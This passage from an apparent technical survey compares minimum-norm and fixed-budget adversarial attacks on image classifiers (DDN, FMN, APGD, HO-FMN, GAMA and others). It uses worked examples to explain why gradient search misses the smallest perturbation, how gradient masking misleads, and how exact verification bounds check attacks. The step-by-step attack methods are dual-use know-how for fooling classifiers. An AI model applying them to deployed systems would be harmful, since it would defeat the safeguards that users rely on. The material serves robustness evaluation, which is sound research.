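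The final rescaling sets the perturbation's length, so the part of the gradient step that points along δ has no effect on it. Only the part perpendicular to δ matters, and it turns δ towards a more damaging direction. When δ already lies along the gradient, the step has no perpendicular part and δ stops turning. The perturbation then meets the boundary at a right angle, as the weakest perturbation must when the boundary is smooth.

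### Crossing the boundary in the linear example

In the linear example, with weights (1, 7) and a margin of 20, the gradient has the same direction everywhere, so DDN's first step finds the right direction and the remaining steps only adjust the length. The minimum norm is √8 ≈ 2.83. After k failures ε is 1.05^k, which is 2.79 for k = 21 and 2.93 for k = 22, so DDN needs 22 steps to pass the minimum. The first successful perturbation has 0.3 dB more power than the minimum.

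From then on, successes and failures alternate. ε falls to 2.78, rises to 2.92, falls to 2.77 and rises to 2.91. Each pair of steps multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful values fall by 0.25% each time. At step 48, DDN succeeds with a norm of 2.832, which puts its power 0.01 dB above the minimum. Two steps later ε is slightly too small, the attack fails twice in a row, and the cycle begins again from 2.97.

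On a curved boundary, the direction of δ has to change too. For the parabola on which DeepFool went wrong, the margin is 2 − δ₂ − δ₁², and the part of the gradient step perpendicular to δ points away from the vertical axis wherever δ₂ is above 0.5. Once δ is slightly off the axis, small steps turn it until δ₂ = 0.5, the height of the two nearest boundary points, while ε shrinks towards 1.32, their distance from the original input. But if DDN starts exactly at the original input, it never leaves the axis and settles at the tip of the parabola, as DeepFool does.

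### Step length and gradient size

The cross-entropy gradient can be extremely small at the original input and large near the boundary. For the linear model it has length ‖w‖₂ / (1 + e^m), which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at the input, where the margin m is 20, and 3.5 at the boundary. If the attacker multiplies the gradient by a constant chosen to give a step of length 1 at the boundary, the first step is only about four billionths long. A constant large enough for the first step would make later steps far too long. Rescaling every gradient to the same length solves this problem because the gradient already points in the right direction.

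When an attack normalises the gradient, its steps no longer shrink by themselves as it approaches a solution. A sideways step of length 1 at a distance of 2.83 turns the perturbation by 19 degrees, which on a linear model raises the power needed to cause a misclassification by 0.5 dB. Such attacks therefore need a schedule that shortens the steps early enough for the search to settle, but late enough for it to explore first.

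Normalising a gradient doesn't help if the computer has rounded it to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a defended CIFAR-10 network with the same problem. PGD's sign steps ignore the gradient's size, but PGD was still ineffective on this network until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. DDN also uses the cross-entropy loss, so it has the same weakness.

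### DDN against the penalty attack

Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of three data sets. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance over successful attacks and, in brackets, the average number of gradients per image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 1.40 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| Carlini–Wagner, at most 100 iterations and fixed c | 1.59 (100) | 0.173 (91) | 0.986 (48) |
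| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.46 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.42 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |

With 100 iterations, DDN came within 0.4 dB of the full penalty attack on MNIST and beat it by 1.8 dB on ImageNet, where DDN took ten minutes and the penalty attack took 35 hours. When both attacks were limited to 100 iterations, DDN's ImageNet perturbations had 8.2 dB less power, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned the penalty attack for each data set and kept DDN's settings fixed.

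Rony and colleagues also say that DDN beat DeepFool on ImageNet, which is true of the means (0.362 against 0.380). But DeepFool had the lower median, 0.266 against 0.319, a difference of 1.6 dB, and it used only 41 gradients. Rounding may explain part of the gap in medians, because they rounded DDN's images and mention no rounding for DeepFool's. A perturbation of norm 0.266 changes a typical entry of these images by about an eighth of one brightness level, so it would be lost in an ordinary image file, which stores only whole levels.

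### FMN: estimating the distance first

DDN's 22 steps to the boundary are partly wasted, since the margin and its gradient already give an estimate of the distance. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use this estimate in their attack, FMN. Until the first success, FMN sets

ε = ‖δ‖₂ + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖₂,

the perturbation's current length plus the linear formula's distance from the current point to the boundary. In the linear example, this gives 2.83 from the first iteration. With an initial step length of 1, the perturbation grows to 1, then 2, and a third step takes it to the limit, so FMN reaches the boundary in three steps.

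The estimate is poor where the model is nearly flat. Dividing a margin of 20 by a gradient length of 0.01 gives an estimate of 2,000, but no valid change to an MNIST digit can be longer than 28. The size limit then has no effect, and the first successful perturbation may be far from the input.

After the first success, FMN works like DDN, multiplying ε by 1 − γ when the current point is misclassified and by 1 + γ when it is not. But in FMN γ shrinks along a cosine schedule, from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001, so the oscillation around the boundary dies out. When the point is misclassified, FMN also caps ε at the length of the smallest successful perturbation so far. The gradient step size follows a cosine schedule too, shrinking from 1, 5 or 10 to 0.00001.

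FMN follows the gradient of the margin, which is less likely to vanish than the gradient of the cross-entropy. It also shortens perturbations above the limit without lengthening those below it. Pintor and colleagues made this change mainly for other measures of size. For example, stretching every perturbation to full length hinders a search that aims to alter few pixels. FMN can start from x or from an input that the model already misclassifies. In the second case, it first uses binary search to move close to the boundary, as the Brendel–Bethge attack does.

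### How far FMN improved on DDN

Pintor and colleagues ran both attacks on seven networks, with 1,000 test images each and up to 1,000 iterations per run. They either tuned per input, running an attack with several settings and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image, or used one setting for the whole data set. The table shows median ℓ2 distances. "Interval bounds" refers to a training method that computes limits on a network's outputs over all small perturbations.

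| Network | DDN, per input | FMN, per input | DDN, one setting | FMN, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, trained against max-norm attacks | 1.71 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 2.56 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| MNIST, trained with interval bounds | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against max-norm attacks | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
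| CIFAR-10, the same with extra data | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On most of these networks, the two attacks are within 0.5 dB of each other. FMN's largest lead is about 3 dB, on the MNIST network trained against max-norm attacks. On the network trained with interval bounds, DDN needed 1.5 dB less power when the attacks were tuned for each input and 2.6 dB less when they used one setting for all inputs. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hamper FMN's first steps on this network.

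The comparison does not isolate the effect of FMN's rules for ε. Per-input tuning kept the best of ten runs for DDN and the best of twelve for FMN, and half of FMN's runs started from a misclassified input, which DDN could not do. The 3 dB lead could come largely from those extra starting points. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which always starts from a misclassified input, reached 1.34 on the same network.

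FMN's distance estimate did not make it clearly faster either. DDN came within 10% of its final distance in 20 queries or fewer on five of the seven networks, and FMN did so in 7 to 28 queries on the same five. On the other two, DDN needed 136 and 474 queries, and FMN needed 94 and 190.

These distances also lower an earlier estimate of robustness. Rony and colleagues had used DDN for adversarial training, running it for 100 iterations at each training step. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, they reported a robust accuracy of 87.2% for their MNIST network and 67.3% for the one that Mądry and colleagues had trained. FMN's median distance for what appears to be the same Mądry network is 1.23, so its robust accuracy at 1.5 should be below 50%. The figure for the DDN-trained network is much less affected, because FMN reduced that network's median distance only from 2.55 to 2.50. The comparison was not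 quite even, because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against max-norm perturbations.

FMN also outperformed PGD, a fixed-budget attack, on two ImageNet networks at the budget PGD was given. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, PGD fooled the networks on 61.7% and 61.4% of 1,000 images. FMN, which was not given a budget, fooled them on 65.8% and 66.2% with perturbations no larger than 0.15.

### Auto-PGD: a schedule that reacts

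DDN and FMN shorten their steps on a schedule, regardless of how well the search is going. Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's fixed-budget attack, shortens its steps according to its progress. Croce and Hein had noticed that PGD with a fixed step size soon levels off, so running it for 1,000 iterations instead of 100 may add little.

APGD's first step is 2ε long, enough to cross the permitted region from one side to the other. Each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move, and this momentum steadies the search while the steps are long. In a run of 100 iterations, the attack reviews its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step length if either of two conditions holds:

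- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss;
- the step length stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. It therefore explores the permitted region with long steps before refining the best point with short ones. The user only has to set the number of iterations.

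Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained against max-norm attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the strongest single version of PGD. Changing the loss had a larger effect, as the average fell to 48.5% when APGD used the difference of logits ratio (DLR), the same rescaled margin that ALMA uses. For ℓ2 attacks, APGD was again most often the best, but the choice of loss made little difference.

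### APGDmin

Finding a minimum distance with APGD normally requires a separate run for each ε. APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, adjusts ε within a single run. It sets the first ε using the same kind of estimate as FMN, then shrinks ε towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and increases it after a failure. The rate of change decays on a cosine schedule.

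APGD's step lengths are proportional to ε, so APGDmin rescales the step by the same factor whenever it changes the limit. Without this, if ε fell to a quarter of its initial value, a step of twice the initial ε would be eight times the new one, far too long for the smaller region. APGDmin keeps APGD's checkpoints, but after halving the step it returns to the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation instead of the point with the highest loss. The refinement therefore starts near the boundary, whereas the point with the highest loss might lie deep in the misclassified region.

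Scionis and colleagues judge APGDmin mainly by what it adds to ensembles of attacks, so it is hard to tell how much weaker its perturbations are than FMN's when each attack runs alone.

### HO-FMN: tuning the attack to the model

An attack that adjusts its own size limit still depends on its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt FMN so that the attacker can change each of these. It offered three losses (the margin, cross-entropy and DLR) and four ways of taking steps, which gives 12 combinations. Two of the four used gradient descent, either with a cosine schedule or with one that shortens the step for an individual image when its loss stops improving. The other two used Adam and AdaMax. *HO-FMN* also dropped FMN's distance estimate, which would require an extra gradient with some losses. In preliminary tests, the estimate had sped up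 the first steps but had little effect on the final result.

For each combination, Bayesian optimisation tuned settings such as the initial step length and momentum. It first ran the attack eight times with varied settings and recorded the median perturbation size each time. It then fitted a statistical model to predict the median for untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next 24 trials used settings with a low predicted median or high uncertainty.

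The tests used 12 networks trained to resist max-norm attacks and 1,000 images not used in tuning. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points lower under the combination that ranked first in tuning than under ordinary FMN. On the three ImageNet networks, it was 1.9 to 2.6 points lower. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because ordinary FMN started with a step length of 1 in this comparison, while Pintor and colleagues had used initial step lengths of 10 to 1,000 for the max norm.

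Mura and colleagues also report that HO-FMN beat the better of two APGD versions on all but two of the CIFAR-10 networks. For that comparison, they picked the best of three tuned combinations by its results on the test images. With only the combination that ranked first in tuning, HO-FMN was better on four networks, worse on four and level on one. On ImageNet, where they report one combination per network, it was better on all three networks.

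Gradient descent with a cosine schedule and the DLR loss ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. This configuration is close to the original FMN with a different loss and better settings, so the more elaborate optimisers seem to have added little.

Tuning one combination took 263 seconds on 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run of the attack. Tuning all 12 would take about 53 minutes, and the attacker would have to repeat it for each new network. Once tuned, HO-FMN found a median distance of 0.053 in about 5 seconds, while APGD with a binary search over ε took 18 to 20 seconds and reached 0.054. That search's five rounds located ε only to within 0.004, so the two distances are effectively equal.

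### What a moving limit cannot find

Lowering ε shrinks the perturbation but doesn't show which other directions might work. If the model makes no error near the current direction at the smaller radius, the attack raises ε again, even if a smaller perturbation would work on the other side of the input. In the linear example with an extra disc of errors at distance 1, DDN still settles at 2.83. Pintor and colleagues accordingly claim only that FMN converges to a local optimum.

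Because the steps shrink, the attack finds it harder to leave a poor crossing late in a run, and extra iterations mostly refine what it has already found. On the ordinary MNIST network, increasing DDN's iterations from 100 to 1,000 reduced the perturbation power by 0.2 dB. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, DDN's mean distance was 1.84. Keeping the weakest perturbation that DDN, DeepFool or the penalty attack found for each digit lowered the mean to 1.69, a reduction of 0.7 dB. So for some digits, the other attacks found a nearer crossing that DDN missed in 1,000 iterations.

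## Why gradient search can miss the smallest perturbation

A gradient attack can do everything it was designed to do and still cross the decision boundary in the wrong place. An input with a single entry is enough to see how. Let the margin be

m(δ) = (δ + 1)(3 − δ)e^(−δ),

with the original input at δ = 0, where the margin is 3. The margin is zero at δ = −1 and δ = 3, and positive between them. The weakest perturbation is therefore −1, with an energy of 1.

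The slope of the margin is (δ² − 4δ − 1)e^(−δ), which is −1 at the original input. The margin falls towards the right, so gradient descent moves right and meets the boundary at 3, where the energy is 9, or 9.5 dB above the minimum. Nothing in the run indicates a mistake. DeepFool's tangent at the original input is 3 − δ, which correctly predicts a crossing at 3. FMN's distance estimate is also 3. PGD with a budget of 2 stops at δ = 2, where the margin is still 0.41, so the input counts as robust at that budget, although the margin at δ = −2 is −37.

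The margin peaks at δ = 2 − √5 ≈ −0.236, where it is 3.13. Reaching the shorter route from the original input would raise the margin by only 4%, but descent never raises it. Descent leads to −1, the weakest perturbation, from starts below −0.236 and to 3 from starts above it. If the attacker picks the start uniformly between −1 and 1, a run finds the weakest perturbation 38% of the time. Five runs all miss it about 9% of the time, and the attacker needs seven to bring that below 5%.

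The weakest perturbation can also switch sides when the model changes slightly. If training moved the left-hand crossing from −2.99 to −3.01, the weakest perturbation would jump from −2.99 to 3. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) analyses such jumps in the worst-case input because they make the training gradients change abruptly. The jumps also make it risky to save time by starting each attack from the perturbation that worked on the previous version of the model.

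### Restarts in higher dimensions

Suppose the input has n entries, each with the one-entry margin above, and the model's margin is the largest of these n values. The model errs only when every entry has crossed at −1 or 3. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations of crossing points is a local minimum of the energy. The best has −1 in every entry and an energy of n, and each entry that crosses at 3 instead adds 8.

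With ten entries, each starting at a random value between −1 and 1, about one run in 15,000 finds the best combination. An average run sends six entries the wrong way and ends with an energy of 59 instead of 10, which is 7.7 dB above the minimum. The best of 100 restarts typically still has two or three wrong entries, which puts it 4.1 or 5.3 dB above the minimum. With 256 entries, the size of the radio signals discussed earlier, the chance of finding the best combination in one run is about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Even the best of 100,000 restarts would be about 6.9 dB above the minimum.

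The number of restarts an attacker needs depends on the share q of starting points that lead to an acceptable solution, since k restarts all miss with probability (1 − q)^k. For q = 1%, the attacker needs about 300 restarts to bring the probability that all of them miss below 5%. The number of entries n matters only through its effect on q. If the margin depended only on the first entry, 38% of the runs would succeed for any n. A problem with many local minima may need no restarts if nearly all of them are about as good as the best.

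### What 100,000 restarts found

Mądry and colleagues tested whether real networks are like that. They ran PGD on images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, starting from many random points within a max-norm budget around each image. For five images they used 100,000 starts each, and continued every run until the cross-entropy loss stopped rising. They did this on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

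For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, but the runs had not all found the same perturbation. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the straight line between end points, so they were separate local maxima, though even at the dip the loss was well above its value at a random point. Some of the successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, which means that a small step in their direction from that image would lower the loss.

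Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated, much larger maxima might exist, but argued that gradient attacks would struggle to find them.

This is good evidence about the loss at a fixed perturbation size, but much weaker evidence about minimum power. Suppose that in one direction the margin falls steadily from 4 at the image to −2 at distance 4, crossing zero at distance 2.67. In another direction it reaches zero at distance 1 and then declines slowly, also to −2 at distance 4. With two classes, the loss at distance 4 is the same in both directions, but the second needs 8.5 dB less power to cause an error. A max-norm limit hides such differences even more, because sign steps tend to push every entry of a perturbation to +ε or −ε, and all perturbations whose entries end there have the same energy,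 nε².

Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that they are close to the optimum. In the example with 256 entries, about 95% of runs would fall within 0.4 dB of their average, but that average is 7.7 dB above the optimum. The runs agree because each makes many independent wrong turns, and the number of wrong turns hardly varies from run to run. If none of 100,000 starts finds a better solution, we can conclude only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 3 starts in 100,000 lead to one.

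Carlini and Wagner's attack and the Brendel–Bethge attack both follow gradients, but their results on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network differ by 9 dB, which is evidence that gradient search can miss the smallest perturbation.

The conjecture has also weakened somewhat for the max norm, the norm it was made for. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The network classified 53.5% of images correctly under 100 steps of PGD, but only 49.4% under the strongest gradient attack they tried with the same limit. This does not strictly contradict the restart experiment, which compared losses, not errors. With more than two classes, a right and a wrong answer can have the same cross-entropy, so runs with similar losses can differ in whether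 they fool the model.

### Failures with other causes

Non-convexity is one of several reasons an attack can miss a perturbation that exists. Altering the one-entry example can show the others, which need different remedies.

If the model's margin is multiplied by 100, the boundary stays at −1 and 3, but the cross-entropy loss saturates, as it did with defensive distillation. Its gradient at the original input rounds to zero, so the attack does not move. The attacker can test for this by dividing the logits by a constant or using the margin as the loss. Neither change alters which perturbations fool the model, so if the attack then finds more errors, saturation was the cause. In this example, the attack starts moving again and reaches the boundary at 3.

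Suppose instead that the model first rounds its input to the nearest tenth. Its output is then flat except for sudden jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. This is a form of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that gradient masking was common among published defences. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven.

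The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, and lists three kinds. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) summarises how attackers overcome each.

- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, which have no useful derivative, or from numerical instability. The attacker runs the model as it is in the forward pass, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
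- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next, over and over, which amounts to a very deep network. The attacker searches over different variables, chosen so that the gradients keep a reasonable size.

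In the rounding example, the attacker can treat the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged. The slope at the original input is then −1 again, and the attack goes to 3. Removing the masking lets the search start, but doesn't solve the problem of the second crossing.

Two warning signs of gradient masking are a one-step attack that does more damage than a longer one and an attack that makes the model more accurate. A CIFAR-10 network that Sriramanan and colleagues trained on FGSM examples classified 92.9% of clean images correctly and 96.9% of images altered by FGSM. Twenty steps of PGD with the same perturbation limit reduced its accuracy to zero. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, its mean ℓ2 distance was 0.078, compared with 0.108 for an ordinary network, so the training had made it easier to fool, with perturbations 2.8 dB smaller. Researchers also check for masking with attacks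 that use no gradients, though a weak one can miss it too.

An attack can also miss the smallest perturbation by optimizing the wrong function. Lindqvist's own defence doubles the network's outputs to give each class a decoy label, and trains on every image twice, once under its true label and once under a decoy label. To classify an image, the network adds each class's score to that of its decoy. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation tend to stop as soon as the decoy label wins, which the defence counts as a correct answer. Lindqvist reports 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, above the 84.3% that an undefended network reaches on clean images. An attacker who knows the defence can compute the margin from the added scores, which determine the answer, but until someone does so, the 86.2% doesn't show how far away the nearest error is.

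Finally, the attack's code may discard a perturbation that worked. A minimum-norm attack shrinks the perturbation after each success, so on the left side of the example it might visit −1.05, where the model is wrong, and finish at −0.95, where it is right. If the program returns only the last point, the run counts as a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries of the time, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The paper separates failures caused by the loss landscape from those caused by the way the attack runs, and gives each failure an indicator. For this flaw, the indicator is 1 if the final point does not fool the model but an earlier point did, and 0 otherwise. Computing it takes no extra queries if the attack stores the model's output at every step. Fixing the flaw takes no extra queries either, since the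 attack only has to store its best point.

### Restarts, losses and target classes

Sriramanan and colleagues compared several remedies, including their own attack, GAMA, on ten CIFAR-10 networks trained with some form of adversarial training. Every attack ran for 100 steps per start and could change each pixel value by about 8/255. The table gives the mean robust accuracy over the ten networks, calculated from their individual results.

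| Attack | Runs per image | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 56.3% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 55.7% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 1 | 54.8% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 5 random starts | 54.6% |
| FAB | 1 | 53.5% |
| FAB | 5 random starts | 53.3% |
| GAMA | 1 | 53.0% |
| GAMA | 5 random starts | 52.8% |
| Margin loss, one wrong class per run | 5 classes | 52.8% |
| GAMA, one wrong class per run | 5 classes | 52.5% |

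Four additional random starts lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, which is consistent with the narrow range of losses that Mądry and colleagues found. But in Croce and Hein's tests, restarts helped FAB a great deal on the hardened MNIST network.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) uses "random restart" to mean the single random displacement at the start of a PGD run, not a repeated run. This displacement may move the search off a ridge like the tip of the parabola where DeepFool failed, but if the search then goes the wrong way, the attacker needs another full run to try again.

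Targeting one wrong class per run worked better than repeating the same attack. With five runs each, it left robust accuracy 1.8 points lower than APGD with the DLR loss did, although part of that gap may come from the different losses. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the choice of class, because the initial gradient may lead towards one wrong class when the boundary of another is nearer, and random starts often lead back to the same class. In the linear example from the first section, the class that trailed by 25 was closer than the one that trailed by 20. Fixing a wrong class k and reducing f_y − f_k removes the choice between classes, but for a network each resulting problem is still non-convex.

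Targeting takes more runs as the number of classes grows. Five runs cover more than half of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but covering more than half of ImageNet's 999 would take 500. Attackers usually try only the classes with the highest scores, which may leave out the nearest one. Even so, targeting gave a clear advantage in Sriramanan and colleagues' test on 1,000 ImageNet images, while on MNIST it helped only slightly.

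### How the DLR loss works

The difference of logits ratio is the rescaled margin that ALMA also uses. If a correctly classified input has logits a ≥ b ≥ c, counting only the three largest, the attacker increases

DLR = −(a − b) / (a − c).

Logits of 10, 4 and 1 give a DLR loss of −6/9 = −0.67. Since the scale of the logits cancels, large logits alone can't saturate the loss. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR helped APGD far less on Sriramanan and colleagues' ten networks than it had in Croce and Hein's tests. It lowered robust accuracy by only 0.9 points on average, and on three of the ten it left accuracy higher than cross-entropy did. The benefit probably depends on how many of the tested networks have saturated losses.

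The formula has a weakness that may contribute to those poor results. For logits of 10, 4 and 1, raising the runner-up by a small amount h increases the loss by about 0.11h. Lowering the true class by h increases it by only about 0.04h, while lowering the third class by h increases it by about 0.07h, even though that brings the model no closer to an error. If the second and third classes tie, the loss is −1 whatever the true class's logit is. The plain margin gives the true class and the runner-up equal weight and ignores the third class.

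### Guided starts

GAMA tries to get the benefit of several targets in a single run. It increases the runner-up's probability minus the true class's, plus a term

λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x₀)‖₂²,

where p is the vector of class probabilities and x₀ the starting point. The gradient of this term weights each class by how much its probability has changed so far, so a class that has begun to rise receives a further push. λ falls linearly to zero during the run, and the last steps follow the margin alone. Each run starts with +ε or −ε in every entry, chosen at random, which puts it as far from the image as the limit allows.

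A single GAMA run left mean robust accuracy at 53.0%, compared with 52.8% after five runs with the margin loss, each with a different target. FAB came close with one run, but took about six times as long. GAMA's use of probabilities is surprising, because Carlini and Wagner had found losses based on probabilities unreliable. On one adversarially trained network, Sriramanan and colleagues got a stronger attack by using the margin between probabilities instead of logits. That network's probabilities were presumably less extreme than those of the ordinary networks Carlini and Wagner attacked.

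Output Diversified Initialisation (ODI) changes only the starting point of each run. It draws a random weight for each logit and takes a few gradient steps to increase the weighted sum, so the runs begin with different outputs as well as different inputs. In the one-entry example, about half of the draws would first increase the margin by moving the perturbation to the left. A single step of 0.25 would carry it past the peak at −0.236, and the attack would then descend to −1.

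Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of adding two ODI steps to PGD. Accuracy fell by a further 1.1 to 2.0 points on four kinds of defended CIFAR-10 network, but hardly changed on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

### Averaging the gradient

Schwinn and colleagues' main proposal deals with irregular loss surfaces. If a surface has many small bumps, the gradient at one point may reflect only the nearest bump, while the average over a neighbourhood follows the broader slope. In one dimension, the average slope of the margin between −r and r is

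(m(r) − m(−r)) / 2r.

For the one-entry example with r = 1, the average slope is (1.47 − 0)/2 = +0.74. The margin rises to the right on average, so the attack moves left, to the weakest perturbation. If the neighbourhood is too small, with r below about 0.78, the average slope is negative and the attack still moves right.

Sampling many points at each step takes a lot of computation. In a preliminary test on MNIST, the success rate kept rising until each step used about 500 samples. Schwinn and colleagues' attack instead computes one gradient per step, at a randomly displaced point, and combines it with stored gradients from earlier steps, giving less weight to those from distant points. The attack also uses a gradient to adjust the size of the random displacement for each image as it runs.

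The tests used max-norm limits and 1,000 images per data set. Each gradient attack had 2,000 model evaluations per image, which PGD could divide between steps and restarts in several ways. On five kinds of network trained with PGD or TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, averaging reduced robust accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 points more than PGD did. It reached PGD's success rate in 74% of the time PGD took.

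The averaging attack improved most on PGD when networks had masked gradients. One CIFAR-10 defence had 27.1% accuracy under PGD and 0% under the averaging attack. The Brendel–Bethge attack also reduced its accuracy to 0%. SPSA, a gradient-free attack that Schwinn and colleagues used to check for masking, left it at 42.1%. On a network trained with a fast version of FGSM training, averaging fooled 21.4% more images than PGD, but the gradients near the image were almost zero and the loss surface was full of spikes. On a PGD-trained network with a smoother surface, the difference was 0.2%.

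Schwinn and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images, along the direction of a successful attack and along a random direction at right angles to it. Earlier work had reported that the loss of adversarially trained networks rises fastest towards the adversarial example, but Schwinn and colleagues often found that it did not, even for networks trained with PGD. The plots show that the loss is non-convex, but a gain of one or two points suggests that PGD with restarts already handles most of the non-convexity on well-trained networks, at least for max-norm attacks at a fixed budget.

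### Looking past one linear region

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between on and off, such a network is a linear function of its input. The gradient describes this linear piece exactly but contains no information about the next one, which begins where a unit switches. The number of possible on–off patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, so a piece can be very small and a single search step may cross several.

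Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, let the attack account for switching a unit before the input reaches the boundary where the unit switches. They represent each unit's state with a variable between 0 and 1, and make the output depend on these variables as well as on the input. The attack changes the variables in whichever direction helps. A penalty then pulls the input towards a region where the units' actual states match the variables, and when a unit's state doesn't match, the penalty's gradient moves the input towards that unit's boundary.

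On ordinary networks, the new attack did about as well as PGD. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with a max-norm limit of 0.2, PGD fooled the network on 4.92% of images and the new attack on 27.93%. But each step of the new attack took about 17 times as long as a PGD step, so 17 PGD runs with the same number of steps would have taken about the same time. Yu and Gao ran PGD until it converged and compared their attack only with PGD and FGSM, so it is unclear how much of the gap restarts or another loss would have closed.

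They also tested non-convexity more directly by trying to maximise the single output of networks with random weights, where no defence, class choice or saturated loss could interfere. They used nine search methods, including gradient descent with random disturbances and partial versions of their own attack. The average outputs differed by at most 8%, 5% and 6% on three networks of different sizes, and the full attack did best each time. Like the restart experiment, this suggests that local optima in ReLU networks often have similar values, though here too the true optimum is unknown and a small difference in output can mean a large difference in distance.

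### Better convergence does not find the other crossing

Some attacks fail to settle even when the problem is convex. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that sign steps can have this effect. Suppose an attacker wants to minimise

2|δ₁ − δ₂| + |δ₁ + δ₂|,

which is convex and lowest at (0, 0). The first term always decides the signs of the gradient, which are opposite, so every sign step raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount. An attack that starts at (2, 0.1) with steps of 0.25 keeps δ₁ + δ₂ at 2.1 forever. Shorter steps don't help. Steps along the gradient itself also reduce the sum, so attacks that use the ℓ2-normalised gradient avoid this particular trap.

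Tao and colleagues show that a sign step is a gradient step with each entry divided by its current absolute value. Their attack, AdaMI, instead accumulates past gradients into a momentum vector, keeps a running average of the square of each momentum entry, and divides each entry of the step by the square root of that average. They prove that AdaMI converges at the best possible rate on convex problems. Their main practical aim is to make adversarial examples built on one network fool others as well, rather than to measure robustness, and they report that AdaMI improves this transfer.

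No single combination of optimiser, loss and starting rule seems to be best in every setting. Sheatsley and colleagues split known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, which they ran on seven data sets. The ranking of the attacks changed with the data, the limit on the perturbation and whether the network had been adversarially trained. How much a component helped also depended on the other components in the attack.

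A convergence proof for convex problems also does not guarantee success when there is a second crossing. In the one-entry example with a budget of 2, AdaMI starting from the original input would move right, as PGD does, and end at δ = 2, where the model is still correct.

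## Checking attacks against exact minima on small networks

In the previous section's one-entry example, a formula for the margin showed both crossings, so we could see that the attack had used 9.5 dB too much power. We can't read the crossings of a trained network from a formula in this way. An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum, so checking it also requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some length changes the model's answer. When the two bounds are equal, the attack has found the weakest perturbation that changes the answer.

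The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses successful attacks as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and proofs as a lower bound. For one MNIST network and a max-norm limit of 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the test images, while an earlier certification method ruled out errors on all but 5.82%. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* used an exact solver to show that the true error rate is 4.38%.

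### One convex problem per region

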